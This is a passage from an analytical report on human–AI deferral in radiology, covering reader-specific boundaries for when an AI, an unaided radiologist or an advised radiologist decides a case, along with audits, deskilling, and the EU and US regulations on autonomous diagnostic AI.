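| First year | Radiologists reject all 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | Radiologists reject all 30 false alarms |
| Second year | They reject only the 12 false alarms | They reject 12 false alarms and accept 18 |
| Wrong decisions, first and second year | 18, then 0 | 0, then 18 |

To decide between them, someone would have to check the flags against an independent reference standard. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no such standard because they took the diagnoses from the radiologists' own reports.

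The overall diagnosis rate doesn't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting an extra 18 flags in every 100 would raise the diagnosis rate by about 1.9 percentage points if nothing else changed. The monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could easily hide an effect of that size.

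Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second in 65% of patients, and both found one in 31%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. Doctors also don't choose patients for a second scan at random, and clots can form or dissolve between scans, so the second scan doesn't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first.

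During the study, the vendor also improved the tool's interface, some radiologists left and others joined, and fear of lawsuits may have made it harder to reject a flag.

Large differences between radiologists remained after five years. The radiologist at the 95th percentile of rejection rates rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero. Years of experience made no clear difference.

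Some of this spread is probably luck. The tool flagged roughly 6,700 scans, or about 36 for each radiologist who used it, which is perhaps seven a year. If every radiologist received seven flags and had the same 12% chance of rejecting each one, about one in 24 would reject at least three, a rejection rate of 43% or more. The rebound in the upper percentiles may therefore be weak evidence of how any individual changed. Real differences between radiologists are still likely, since the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also found them, but the published percentiles overstate them.

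Radiologists may also have used the alerts in different ways. Those who opened the AI's picture of the suspected clot for about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of flags. Those who rarely opened it and those who opened it most often both accepted about 81%. The researchers suggest that those who rarely opened it ignored the alerts, while those who opened it most often examined them critically. If so, two radiologists with the same rejection rate could differ greatly in *a*₀, so a hospital could not set their boundaries from rejection rates alone.

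A reader's reliance on the AI can also fall over time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers and radiography students used an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their trust in it declined during the study. If a hospital measures a reader's accuracy with AI in the first month, that figure may therefore be wrong a year later, and the hospital can't know in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

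### What the handover itself tells the reader

Even when the AI's answer is hidden, a radiologist is not reading unaided, because she learns something from being handed the case. If the AI closes the clearly normal cases, she knows that it did not clear any case on her list.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much a reader's behaviour can differ when many of the cases have disease. Three breast radiologists read mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, with the usual double reading and discussion. Half of the women had cancer, but the radiologists did not know the share.

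| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study list, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was on the list and unconsciously began to flag more cases. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier experiment in which radiologists missed fewer of the same cancers in a test set than in their ordinary work.

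But readers becoming quicker to flag probably isn't the whole explanation. A simple bell-curve model of their judgements predicts that this change alone would have lowered specificity to about 94%, not 67%. The study radiologists were different people from the original readers, and they had no earlier images or patient history to help them dismiss harmless findings. They also knew that no woman would be recalled because of their answers.

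Adding the AI brought the readers' flagging rate part of the way back down. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it flagged far less often than the readers did. With the AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The radiologist who did all the second readings withdrew 41% of her flags after seeing the AI's result, compared with 21% for the two who shared the first readings. About two thirds of the withdrawn flags were false alarms.

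A reader can reasonably be more suspicious when her list contains a higher proportion of disease. In the earlier screening example, closing the clearly normal examinations multiplied the odds of cancer among the rest by about 2.7. Suppose she sees a faint mass that would normally mean a 10% chance of cancer. Adjusting for the higher odds raises her estimate to 23%. But if the AI kept the case open because of that same mass, she is counting the mass twice, and some or all of the increase is unjustified.

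When an AI hands over a case, readers can also become less suspicious. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all the predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

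For these conditions, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, while those who saw the AI's wrong predictions did so 50% of the time. The deferral message recovered part of that loss. But it also made clinicians significantly more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. All the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not mean the AI had predicted that the condition was absent.

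The clinicians could still see the AI's other predictions for the same patient, so some may have settled for a cause that the AI had named. They also always saw the cases without AI first. Still, the study is direct evidence that people make deferred decisions differently than they would with no AI involved, contrary to what simulations of deferral usually assume.

The direction of the effect may depend on what readers think a deferral means. "Not clearly normal" suggests disease, whereas "the model defers to you" may sound as if the AI looked and found nothing definite. A reader-specific rule also gives each reader a different mix of cases. If a hospital starts sending a radiologist more of the films that the AI rates as almost certainly normal, disease becomes rarer on her list and she may flag less readily. The accuracy that justified the new boundary may then no longer hold, so the hospital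 has to measure it again.

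## Choosing whether to show the AI's opinion with a deferred case

If the display changes a reader's accuracy, the system has three options for each case. The AI can decide it, the reader can decide it without seeing the AI's answer, or the reader can decide it with the answer on the screen. If all errors count equally, the expected losses are

AI decides: 1 − *c*

reader decides unaided: 1 − *u* + T

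reader decides with advice: 1 − [*c* × *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *a*₀] + T′

and the system should choose the option with the smallest loss. As before, *c* is the AI's calibrated confidence, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the reader's accuracy after seeing a right answer and a wrong one. The reader's accuracy without the answer is *u*. T and T′ are the costs of the reader's time, which may differ because checking the AI's marks can lengthen or shorten a reading. If a miss costs more than a false alarm, each accuracy has to be split into a sensitivity and a specificity, as in the two-way rule.

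Reader E is the radiologist from the previous section's example. She is right on 87.5% of films unaided, 95% when she sees a correct AI answer and 60% when she sees a wrong one. Reader F differs only in following wrong advice more often, so she is right on 30% of films when she sees a wrong AI answer. Their accuracy, ignoring reading time, is as follows.

| AI confidence | Either reader alone | E with advice | F with advice | Best option for E | Best option for F |
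|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 75.5% | Reads alone | Reads alone |
| 85% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 85.3% | Reads with advice | Reads alone |
| 90% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% | Reads with advice | AI decides |
| 95% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% | AI decides | AI decides |

Reader E should see the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is between 78.6% and 92.3%. Reader F should never see it, because whenever the AI's confidence is high enough for its answer to help her, the AI would do better deciding the case alone. A rule based on unaided accuracy would treat the two readers the same way.

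Withholding bad advice matters more here than showing good advice. If the AI's confidence is again spread evenly between 50% and 100%, showing E the answer only in the right range adds 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of her caseload, compared with never showing it. Showing it on every deferred film would lower accuracy by 2.4 points for E and 9.6 for F, even with the deferral boundary that works best when the answer is always shown. Real losses would probably be smaller, since a reader who sees that the AI is only 60% confident may give its answer less weight. Still, a hospital that hasn't measured how a reader responds to wrong advice would do better to hide the AI's answer at first.

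*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of how people usually respond to an AI's answer. It pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, of decisions made with and without AI. When the AI was right, people who had first disagreed with it switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had first been right kept their answer 80% of the time. Suppose a radiologist who is right on 87.5% of films responds like this and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. Then her accuracy after seeing a correct AI answer, *a*₁, is 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.34, or 91.8%, and her accuracy after seeing a wrong one, *a*₀, is 0.875 × 0.80, or 70%. She should see the AI's answer only when its confidence is between 80.5% and 89.5%, which covers 18% of films.

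Measuring *a*₀ for one reader takes many films, because only films the AI gets wrong count. With a boundary at 87.5%, the AI is wrong on 31% of deferred films, so a reader has to see its answers on about 64 deferred films to see 20 wrong answers. If E gets 12 of those 20 films right and F gets 6, the 95% intervals are 39% to 78% and 15% to 52%, which overlap. A hospital could collect the data faster by choosing archived films that the AI is known to get wrong, but then readers might notice how often it errs and trust it less than they would at work.

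### A test with real chest X-ray readings

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (September 2026), Sun, Strong and Noble tested a rule with these three options on Collab-CXR, the public data from the large chest X-ray experiment. They kept the AI fixed, as a hospital with a locked product would have to, and trained a separate network to choose an option for each of 14 findings on each film.

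| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readers unaided | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Readers with AI advice on every case | 92.3% |
| Best rule with two options (AI or unaided reader) | 92.0% |
| Best rule with three options | 97.5% |

The three-option rule deferred 38.2% of cases. The ordinary two-option rule did no better than the AI alone.

The study does not test reader-specific rules. Each film had answers from up to ten radiologists, in varying combinations, which left too few cases to fit a separate rule for each radiologist. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the answers into two artificial readers, one with AI advice and one without. A pooled opinion hides the difference between readers like E and F, and it may also be more accurate than that of any one radiologist on duty.

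They repeated the test on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The three-option rule reached 98.8% on CheXpert and 96.9% on VinDr-CXR, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-option rule. Real people made the unaided readings, but the researchers simulated both the AI and the readers' answers with AI advice, so these results can't show how radiologists respond to advice.

### Why the name of the finding was enough

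The network also reached 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the name of the finding. Adding the AI's output didn't help, and adding a general numerical description of the image lowered accuracy to between 93.1% and 94.4%. A rule based only on the name is a list with 14 entries. It might send every fracture question to a reader who sees the AI's advice and leave every effusion question to the AI, but it can't separate films where the AI's output is uncertain from other films with the same finding in question.

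Such a list can score well partly because most findings are absent from most films. In the analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, about 94% of answers concerned absent findings. If the share is similar for these 14 findings, a program that always answered "absent" would be more accurate than the AI, the readers, or the readers with advice. For a rare finding, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, so the list can improve its accuracy by choosing whoever raises the fewest false alarms. That may be the wrong choice if misses do serious harm. Sun and colleagues report only accuracy.

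The size of the gain is also hard to explain. The error rate fell from 7.7% for readers with advice to 2.5%, so the list would have to remove two thirds of the errors just by matching findings to options. The two-option rule also used the names, but it did not beat the AI. If that rule was well fitted, the unaided readers were not clearly better than the AI on any finding. Since their overall accuracy was almost equal to the AI's, they must then have been about equal to it on every finding. To produce the gain, readers with advice would have to be far better than both on some findings and far worse than both on others.

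That pattern would be strange, and it doesn't match the paper's own simulations, which Sun and colleagues designed to be consistent with Collab-CXR. In those simulations, readers with advice fell between the AI and the unaided readers on all but 7% to 14% of findings. If advised readers are always in between, a list that chooses between the AI and unaided readers can do as well as one that can also show advice. The researchers suspect that their two-option network overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of the training data, although a list of 14 entries leaves little room for that. The 5.5-point gap between the two rules may therefore reflect how the researchers trained or scored them more than the value of choosing when to show advice.

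A second analysis of the same experiment found a much smaller gain. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* gave a network the same three options for two findings, airspace opacity and an abnormal outline of the heart and central chest, and tested it on 65 X-rays. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close the stated probability was to the truth. With no penalty for consulting a reader, the best single policy was to show every case to a reader with advice, and choosing case by case improved the score by 0.025. A fixed rule for each finding, leaving the heart question to the AI and sending the opacity question to readers with advice, would have achieved about half of that gain. With a penalty of 0.02 for consulting a reader, the network still sent 54% of the opacity questions to readers but fewer than 2% of the heart questions. With a penalty of 0.10,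 it sent none of either. This network also had no information about which radiologist would receive a case.

Hemmer and colleagues used a radiologist's real chest X-ray readings in 2023, and CoDoC had been fitted to real clinical decisions before that. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far in describing their study as the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. The original chest X-ray experiment had also already compared the same three options.

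### One curve for human accuracy

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, proposes choosing among the three options by measuring one curve instead of training a network. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.) To measure the curve, researchers show people *x*, the AI's calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", on many cases. The curve, V(*x*), is how often people are right at each level of *x*.

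The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide where V(*x*) is lower than that. Otherwise a person should decide, and how much of the AI's opinion to show them depends on the shape of V(*x*). Showing the exact probability is best if the curve is convex (curved upward like a bowl), but if it has a hump, showing only the average probability for a group of cases can be better.

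The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because a designer needs to know nothing else about the people, assuming that their accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. Under this assumption, hiding the AI's opinion has the same effect as telling people the average probability for all the cases they receive, so V can predict their accuracy under displays that nobody has tried. V already includes the effects of people distrusting the AI, misjudging probabilities or putting in less effort.

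They tested this with online participants who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, which was right on 73.3% of statements. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's probability that each statement was true. They were less accurate than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate in between. When it was 50%, which favors neither answer, they were right 62% of the time. In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five policies based on these results.

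| Overall accuracy | People decide everything | AI decides the cases it is confident about |
|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion hidden | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| AI's opinion shown | 72.3% | 74.9% |

The AI's advice was useful when people had to decide every case. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, its advice on the rest added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The AI was unsure about these remaining cases, so its opinion on them contained little information.

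The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies. The largest error was for people who decided everything without advice. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky predicted little benefit from personalising the policy. They split participants in half by their understanding of the instructions, earlier accuracy, effort or overconfidence, and calculated the best policy for each half. Predicted accuracy rose by at most 0.5 points. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a reader close to the average loses almost nothing under a shared boundary. But the result for each half is an average over many people, so it is weak evidence about the few unusual readers who would gain most.

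### Whether the result carries over to radiology

The participants were not professionals, and they made different mistakes from radiologists. They mostly overrated their own judgement, while the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The same kind of equation, fitted to each group's answers, estimates the weight people gave to the AI's evidence and to their own. An ideal reader would give each a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6, while the radiologists gave 0.26 and about 0.9. Because the groups make different mistakes, a curve measured in one can't be used for the other.

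The assumption behind the method is also less plausible in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky acknowledge, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* emphasises, that it can fail when a person and an AI rely on the same evidence. In the fact-checking task, the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A radiologist and an AI look at the same film, so their assessments are probably more correlated. According to the *Bayesian Framework*, if much of the evidence is shared and the reader double-counts it, showing the AI's opinion is never the best option, which leaves a choice between the AI alone and the reader alone.

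A hospital can still use the method, but it needs a second curve. Readings with advice show where the AI should decide instead of an advised reader, regardless of the overlap. To find out whether hiding the advice would be even better, the hospital has to measure unadvised accuracy rather than predict it from V. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw scores between about 20% and 60%, which is a good reason to hide uncertain scores for ordinary chest films.

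Screening may be different, because the AI should defer a wider range of cases when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the fact-checking experiment, people received statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%. The odds at the top of that range are only about 4.5 times those at the bottom, so the AI's opinion distinguishes little between cases. In the earlier example, where a miss was as bad as 20 false alarms, the reader received films with a disease probability between 1.1% and 28.6%, and the odds differ by a factor of 36. Telling her whether a film is near 1% or near 28% therefore gives her much more information, and a mark on the image also shows her where to look. The finding that advice adds almost nothing shouldn't be applied to screening without a test.

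Low scores also carry a risk, because readers may look less carefully. In the fact-checking task, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in theory that advice can make decisions worse even if people reason correctly, because further checking can seem not worth the effort. The measured harm in the fact-checking experiment was modest, and showing the AI's opinion barely changed the time people took when the probability was between 25% and 75%. But a 2% chance of cancer looks like a confident prediction, and a reader's care matters most in such cases.

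How much people add also depends on the AI. Using the same curve, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but they would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy instead of 2.3. If people decided every statement with the new AI's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's own. CoDoC's tuberculosis results showed the same limit with real radiologists.

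### Correcting how readers use advice

A hospital could try to improve how readers use the AI's advice instead of hiding it. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, studied more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays. The clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points, but appropriate reliance, the measure the researchers propose, stayed well below 50%. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. The researchers want developers, hospitals and regulators to measure reliance as well as accuracy. Those measurements would help a hospital set a rule for each reader, which requires separate estimates of how that reader responds to right and wrong answers from the AI.

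Designers could counter under-reliance by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for instance by displaying 100% when the true figure is 75%. In the fact-checking task, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky predicted an accuracy of 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for true figures. Exaggeration would also prevent radiologists from checking whether the tool is calibrated.

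Training would have to target whichever mistake reduces accuracy more. In the model fitted to the fact-checkers, correcting their overconfidence in their own judgement would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their underuse of the AI by only 0.1. The radiologists' weights suggest correcting underuse first, though the earlier warning about double-counting applies. Explanations don't seem to solve the problem, since adding them to the AI's advice brought no improvement in a dataset of dermatologists analysed by Berger and colleagues.

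Berger and colleagues prefer to have a person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, with a second person deciding if the two disagree. They simulated this by recombining the unaided answers in their ten datasets. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

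The advantage would probably be smaller for deferred cases. The method gained 10.4 points over advice on cases where the AI was right and lost 11.9 where it was wrong, and the AI was right on 77% of all cases. The AI would be right on only 69% of the deferred films in the example above, so the advantage would be about 3.4 points if the same gains and losses applied. None of the datasets came from radiology. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at night also has no second person to ask.

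When only one reader is available, the AI could decide the cases that the reader finds uncertain. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested this with four junior radiologists in Iran. Each read 300 examinations, a fifth of them with cancer, and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's marks and risk score. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided the cases that the reader still marked as uncertain.

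| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with AI advice | 59.0% or 70.5% | 82.4% or 86.5% |
| Same, but AI decides uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |

The first row has two figures because the study scored uncertain answers in two ways. Specificity improved under both, but sensitivity improved under only one. In the abstract, the 91.1% is for a different arrangement, but in the results table and the discussion it is for this one. The test set also excluded examinations that experts had rated "probably benign", which may have removed many of the hardest cases for the AI.

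This arrangement reverses the usual direction of deferral, and its effect also depends on the radiologist. The four radiologists marked between 8.5% and 22.6% of their cases as uncertain, so the AI would decide nearly three times as many cases for one of them as for another. If the radiologist who marked the most cases is merely cautious, some of those cases would be better left with her.

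## Introducing and maintaining reader-specific deferral in a hospital

No hospital has reported using a deferral rule that changes with the radiologist on duty. Hospitals have tried the early steps towards one, mostly in breast screening, but the later steps are still proposals.

| Stage | What the hospital does | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The AI scores every case and readers don't see the result | Yes, in London and Aberdeen |
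| Average-reader rule | Fits one boundary to local data, then lets the AI close cases | Often on past cases; in clinics, radiologists have almost always still read every case |
| Warm-up cases | Each reader answers a small context set | Britain and Australia use test sets in screening, but not to set deferral boundaries |
| Small personal adjustments | Moves each reader's boundary part of the way towards its estimated best place | No, only simulations |
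| Scheduled review | Rechecks the AI, the shared boundary and each reader | Radiology societies recommend yearly checks of the AI; reviewing each reader's boundary is a proposal |

A silent run tests the hospital's computer systems as well as the AI. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues hid the AI's results until the ordinary readers had made their final decision. Images from 29% of the women did not reach the AI because a coding error in an older IT system ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI rejected a tenth of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. It gave a result for only about 63% of eligible women, so a hospital that had already scheduled fewer readers would have been badly short-staffed.

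While the AI runs silently, readers still decide every case. This is the hospital's last chance to record their decisions on all the cases that the AI will later decide itself, so it should store each decision with the AI's score and version number.

Next, the hospital introduces the average-reader rule. Brady and colleagues suggest judging each kind of AI error by how often it occurs, how likely staff are to notice and correct it, and how much harm it does if they don't. Staff have almost no chance to notice an error when the AI closes a case alone, so the hospital should at first let it close only the cases in which its confidence is highest. Brady and colleagues also want a simple way to switch autonomous AI off.

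The silent run provides a first context set for each current reader, and the hospital can add archived cases near the shared boundary if a set has gaps. A radiologist who joins later can work under the average-reader rule until they have read the cases for their own context set during induction.

Small personal adjustments can bring most of the benefit. Reader B from the earlier example needs a boundary of 80%, and the shared one is 87.5%. If the hospital allows no one's boundary to move by more than 5 points, hers stops at 82.5%. This recovers eight ninths of the possible gain, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the boundary she needs. The limit also reduces the harm when an average reader has an unlucky context set, since a 5-point error in the boundary adds at most one misread film in 400.

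### The cases nobody reads

Once the AI keeps a type of case, the hospital stops recording readers' decisions on it. Suppose a reader is right on 77.5% of fracture films, and the AI's confidence on these films is spread evenly between 80% and 100%. The AI keeps them all, as it should. The reader then takes a course and reaches 90%. She should now get half of the fracture films, but the hospital's estimate of her accuracy stays at 77.5% because she never reads one. This causes one unnecessary error in every 40 fracture films.

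Only estimates that are too low persist in this way, because a reader whose estimate is too high still reads the films that reveal the error. An unlucky run therefore affects a reader's estimate for longer than a lucky one, and over the years the AI could take over more of the caseload without having improved.

The same gap affects monitoring of the AI. Brady and colleagues describe a common method that compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report, but cases the AI closes alone have no such report. For autonomous AI, they suggest checking a random sample of cases against a reference standard. If a radiologist reads the sampled cases without seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can also use the sample to measure that radiologist's performance.

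Suppose 500 films a month arrive during reader B's shifts, and the AI's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. With her boundary at 80%, the audit could look like this:

| AI confidence | Films per month | Share she reads | Audit films per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 300 | All | None needed |
| 80% to 87.5% | 75 | 1 in 4 | About 19 |
| 87.5% to 100% | 125 | 1 in 50 | 2 or 3 |

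The audit adds about 21 films a month to the radiologist's reading, or 7%. Eight such readers would need about 170 audit films a month. To have an 80% chance of showing that she has improved from 80% to 87.5% on the films just above her boundary, the hospital needs about 200 such films. Collecting them takes about 11 months, so a yearly review of her boundary would be about right. The audit is meant to find improvements on the films she no longer gets. If she had improved on every kind of film, the hospital could detect it much sooner from her 300 ordinary films a month, as long as someone checked the answers.

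Audit films should look like any other film on her list, since readers may behave differently if they know the AI was confident. The AI's answer can stand as a provisional report, and a second radiologist can decide when the reader and the AI disagree. Such disagreements would happen about five times a month if the improved reader's errors were unrelated to the AI's. When the reader and the AI agree, the hospital could count their answer as right for the time being. About 3% of these shared answers would be wrong, and more if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

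Random audits can measure false alarms, but they work much less well for missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 2,000 women a month, 12 of whom have cancer, and the AI closes 63% of the examinations, including 3% of those with cancer. The AI would then close an examination with cancer about once every three months. Auditing one closed examination in 20 would require 63 readings a month and would include one of these cancers about once every four and a half years. To measure missed cancers, the programme also has to add archived cases with known cancers and follow up the women whose cases the AI closed.

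### When to distrust an old estimate

| Event | What becomes doubtful | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| New AI version | The meaning of the scores, and how readers respond to them | Run the new version silently, rescore stored cases and refit the boundaries |
| New scanner or scanner software | The AI's and the readers' accuracy on those images | Send more of that machine's cases to readers until it has checked them |
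| Long absence | The reader's accuracy | Give less weight to old reads and collect new warm-up cases |
| Unusual run of errors | The reader's accuracy, or the difficulty of recent cases | Look for a cause, add a second reader and collect new cases |

If readers read cases without seeing the AI's opinion, the hospital can run stored cases through a new AI version and reuse the readers' past decisions. For cases that the old version kept, the hospital has reader decisions only from the silent run and the audits. If the screen shows the AI's opinion, the hospital needs new reads, because readers may respond differently to the new version's marks and scores.

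Brady and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI for brain haemorrhage that becomes less accurate on one CT scanner after a software upgrade. Accuracy averaged across the hospital could hide this, so the records should include the machine and its software version. The hospital could then suspend autonomous decisions for that scanner alone.

When a reader returns from an absence, the hospital should keep its estimate of her accuracy but treat it as less certain. Suppose she had 180 right answers out of 200 before she left, and the hospital adds the group average of 87.5% as if it were another 40 cases. Her estimated accuracy is 89.6%. If the hospital then counts each old answer as half a case, the estimate drops only to 89.3%, but new answers change it more. If she gets 15 of her next 20 cases right, her estimate falls to 87.5%, compared with 88.5% if the old answers had kept their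 full weight.

How much weight to remove is a matter of judgement, but American mammography offers a precedent. Federal regulations (21 CFR 900.12) require interpreting physicians to read 960 mammograms every 24 months. Those who fall short must read either 240 under supervision or enough to bring their total up to 960, whichever is fewer, before they work independently again.

The hospital also needs a warning level for sudden changes, such as 39 or fewer films right out of 50. A reader whose true accuracy is 90% will score that low about once in every 106 batches. With eight such readers and one batch each per quarter, there would be a false alarm about every three years. After an alarm, the hospital should check both the cases and the reader, because a batch of unusually hard films can look like a decline in skill. It should not automatically return everyone to the shared boundary. That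 would send more films to a reader who was already below average, just after her results had got worse.

### When no suitable reader is on duty

The basic rule chooses the better of the available options even if both are bad. Suppose at 3 a.m. the AI is 65% confident about a film and the stand-in would be right 70% of the time. The rule sends her the film, and she gets 30 out of 100 such films wrong. A chest specialist who arrives at 8 a.m. would get only 6 wrong.

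The system therefore needs the option of waiting. The expected harm from waiting is the later reader's error rate plus the harm from the delay. Here, waiting prevents 24 errors per 100 films, so waiting is worthwhile if delaying 100 films does less harm than 24 errors. A screening mammogram can usually wait, but an X-ray of a patient who is struggling to breathe can't. In that case, the stand-in could give a provisional report for the specialist to check in the morning, or the hospital could send the film to a remote radiologist.

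The AI shouldn't be allowed to decide more cases because the right reader is absent. The two European products that decide cases alone may close only normal ones, so a suspicious film has to wait for a human even if the AI would be more accurate than the person on duty. The hospital also needs a plan for outages. If an AI normally closes 63% of examinations, radiologists have 2.7 times as many to read when it fails.

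### Objections from staff and patients

A reader-specific rule gives stronger readers more work. In the earlier example, reader A received 90% of films and reader B received 60%. Moving A's boundary only halfway to its optimal position would reduce her share to 82.5% and keep three quarters of the accuracy gain. The hospital could also give her fewer shifts or more time per film.

Counting films underestimates the remaining work, because removing clearly normal cases leaves the ones that take longer. When the Aberdeen readers reviewed cases that the AI had flagged, they recalled 0.8% of the women whose review took less than 30 seconds, but 5 of the 16 whose review took two to five minutes. That study measured workload savings in readings, not hours. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed in their simulations that changing the workload doesn't affect accuracy.

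Weaker readers may lose practice, because the tool defers fewer films to radiologists whose estimated accuracy is low. This could reduce their skill and lower the estimate further. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists may lose skills they still need when a tool fails, but they give no measurements.

Some evidence that doctors may lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The AI also worked alongside these doctors,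 whereas deferral takes cases away from radiologists altogether, so the effect on radiologists could be smaller or larger.

Deferral could also leave some radiologists with too few cases. A radiologist who would otherwise read 1,000 mammograms a year would read only 740 in two years if an AI closed 63% of them, below the American two-year minimum of 960. Audit films give readers some practice on cases they would otherwise never see. Sending a reader more films from just above her boundary would add few errors. For reader B, an extra 25 out of 500 a month would cause about one more error every three months.

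Staff may fear that managers will use personal accuracy scores to discipline them, and this is reasonable because a single year's scores can make a good reader look poor. The hospital could show each reader's scores only to that reader and the people who maintain the rule. It can't ignore evidence that a reader is endangering patients, so it should agree with staff in advance on what would trigger a separate investigation and who would conduct it.

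The scores also create incentives. A salaried radiologist could reduce her workload by deliberately doing badly on the warm-up cases. Unmarked audit cases make this harder, but they don't solve the problem that a radiologist paid per film would lose income after a bad result.

Patients could complain that the shift they arrive on affects whether the AI or a radiologist decides their case. Diagnostic accuracy already depends on the shift, and a reader-specific rule doesn't make it more equal. In the example with A and B, accuracy rises equally for both readers' patients, so the gap remains 11.25 points. To narrow it, the hospital would have to hold B's difficult cases for A or change the rota. The hospital should also compare error rates between groups of patients. If older patients tend to arrive at night and the night readers have low boundaries, the AI will decide more of these patients'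 cases, and it may be less accurate for them.

### What the law says in 2026

In principle, European law allows an AI to decide cases alone, as the certificates for ChestLink and Vara show. The EU's AI Act will add human oversight duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties don't require a human to check every case, although two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

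Other EU laws already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The radiation protection directive (2013/59/Euratom) requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of its result. A hospital therefore needs to check national rules as well as the product's certificate.

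The United States has no general ban either. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. Federal mammography regulations, however, require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so an AI cannot finalise a mammogram report alone.

**Changing the rule after approval.** Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A vendor's plan could specify how far a reader's boundary may move, what data are needed before it moves, and when it must return to the shared boundary. Without a plan, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness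 generally needs a new FDA submission.

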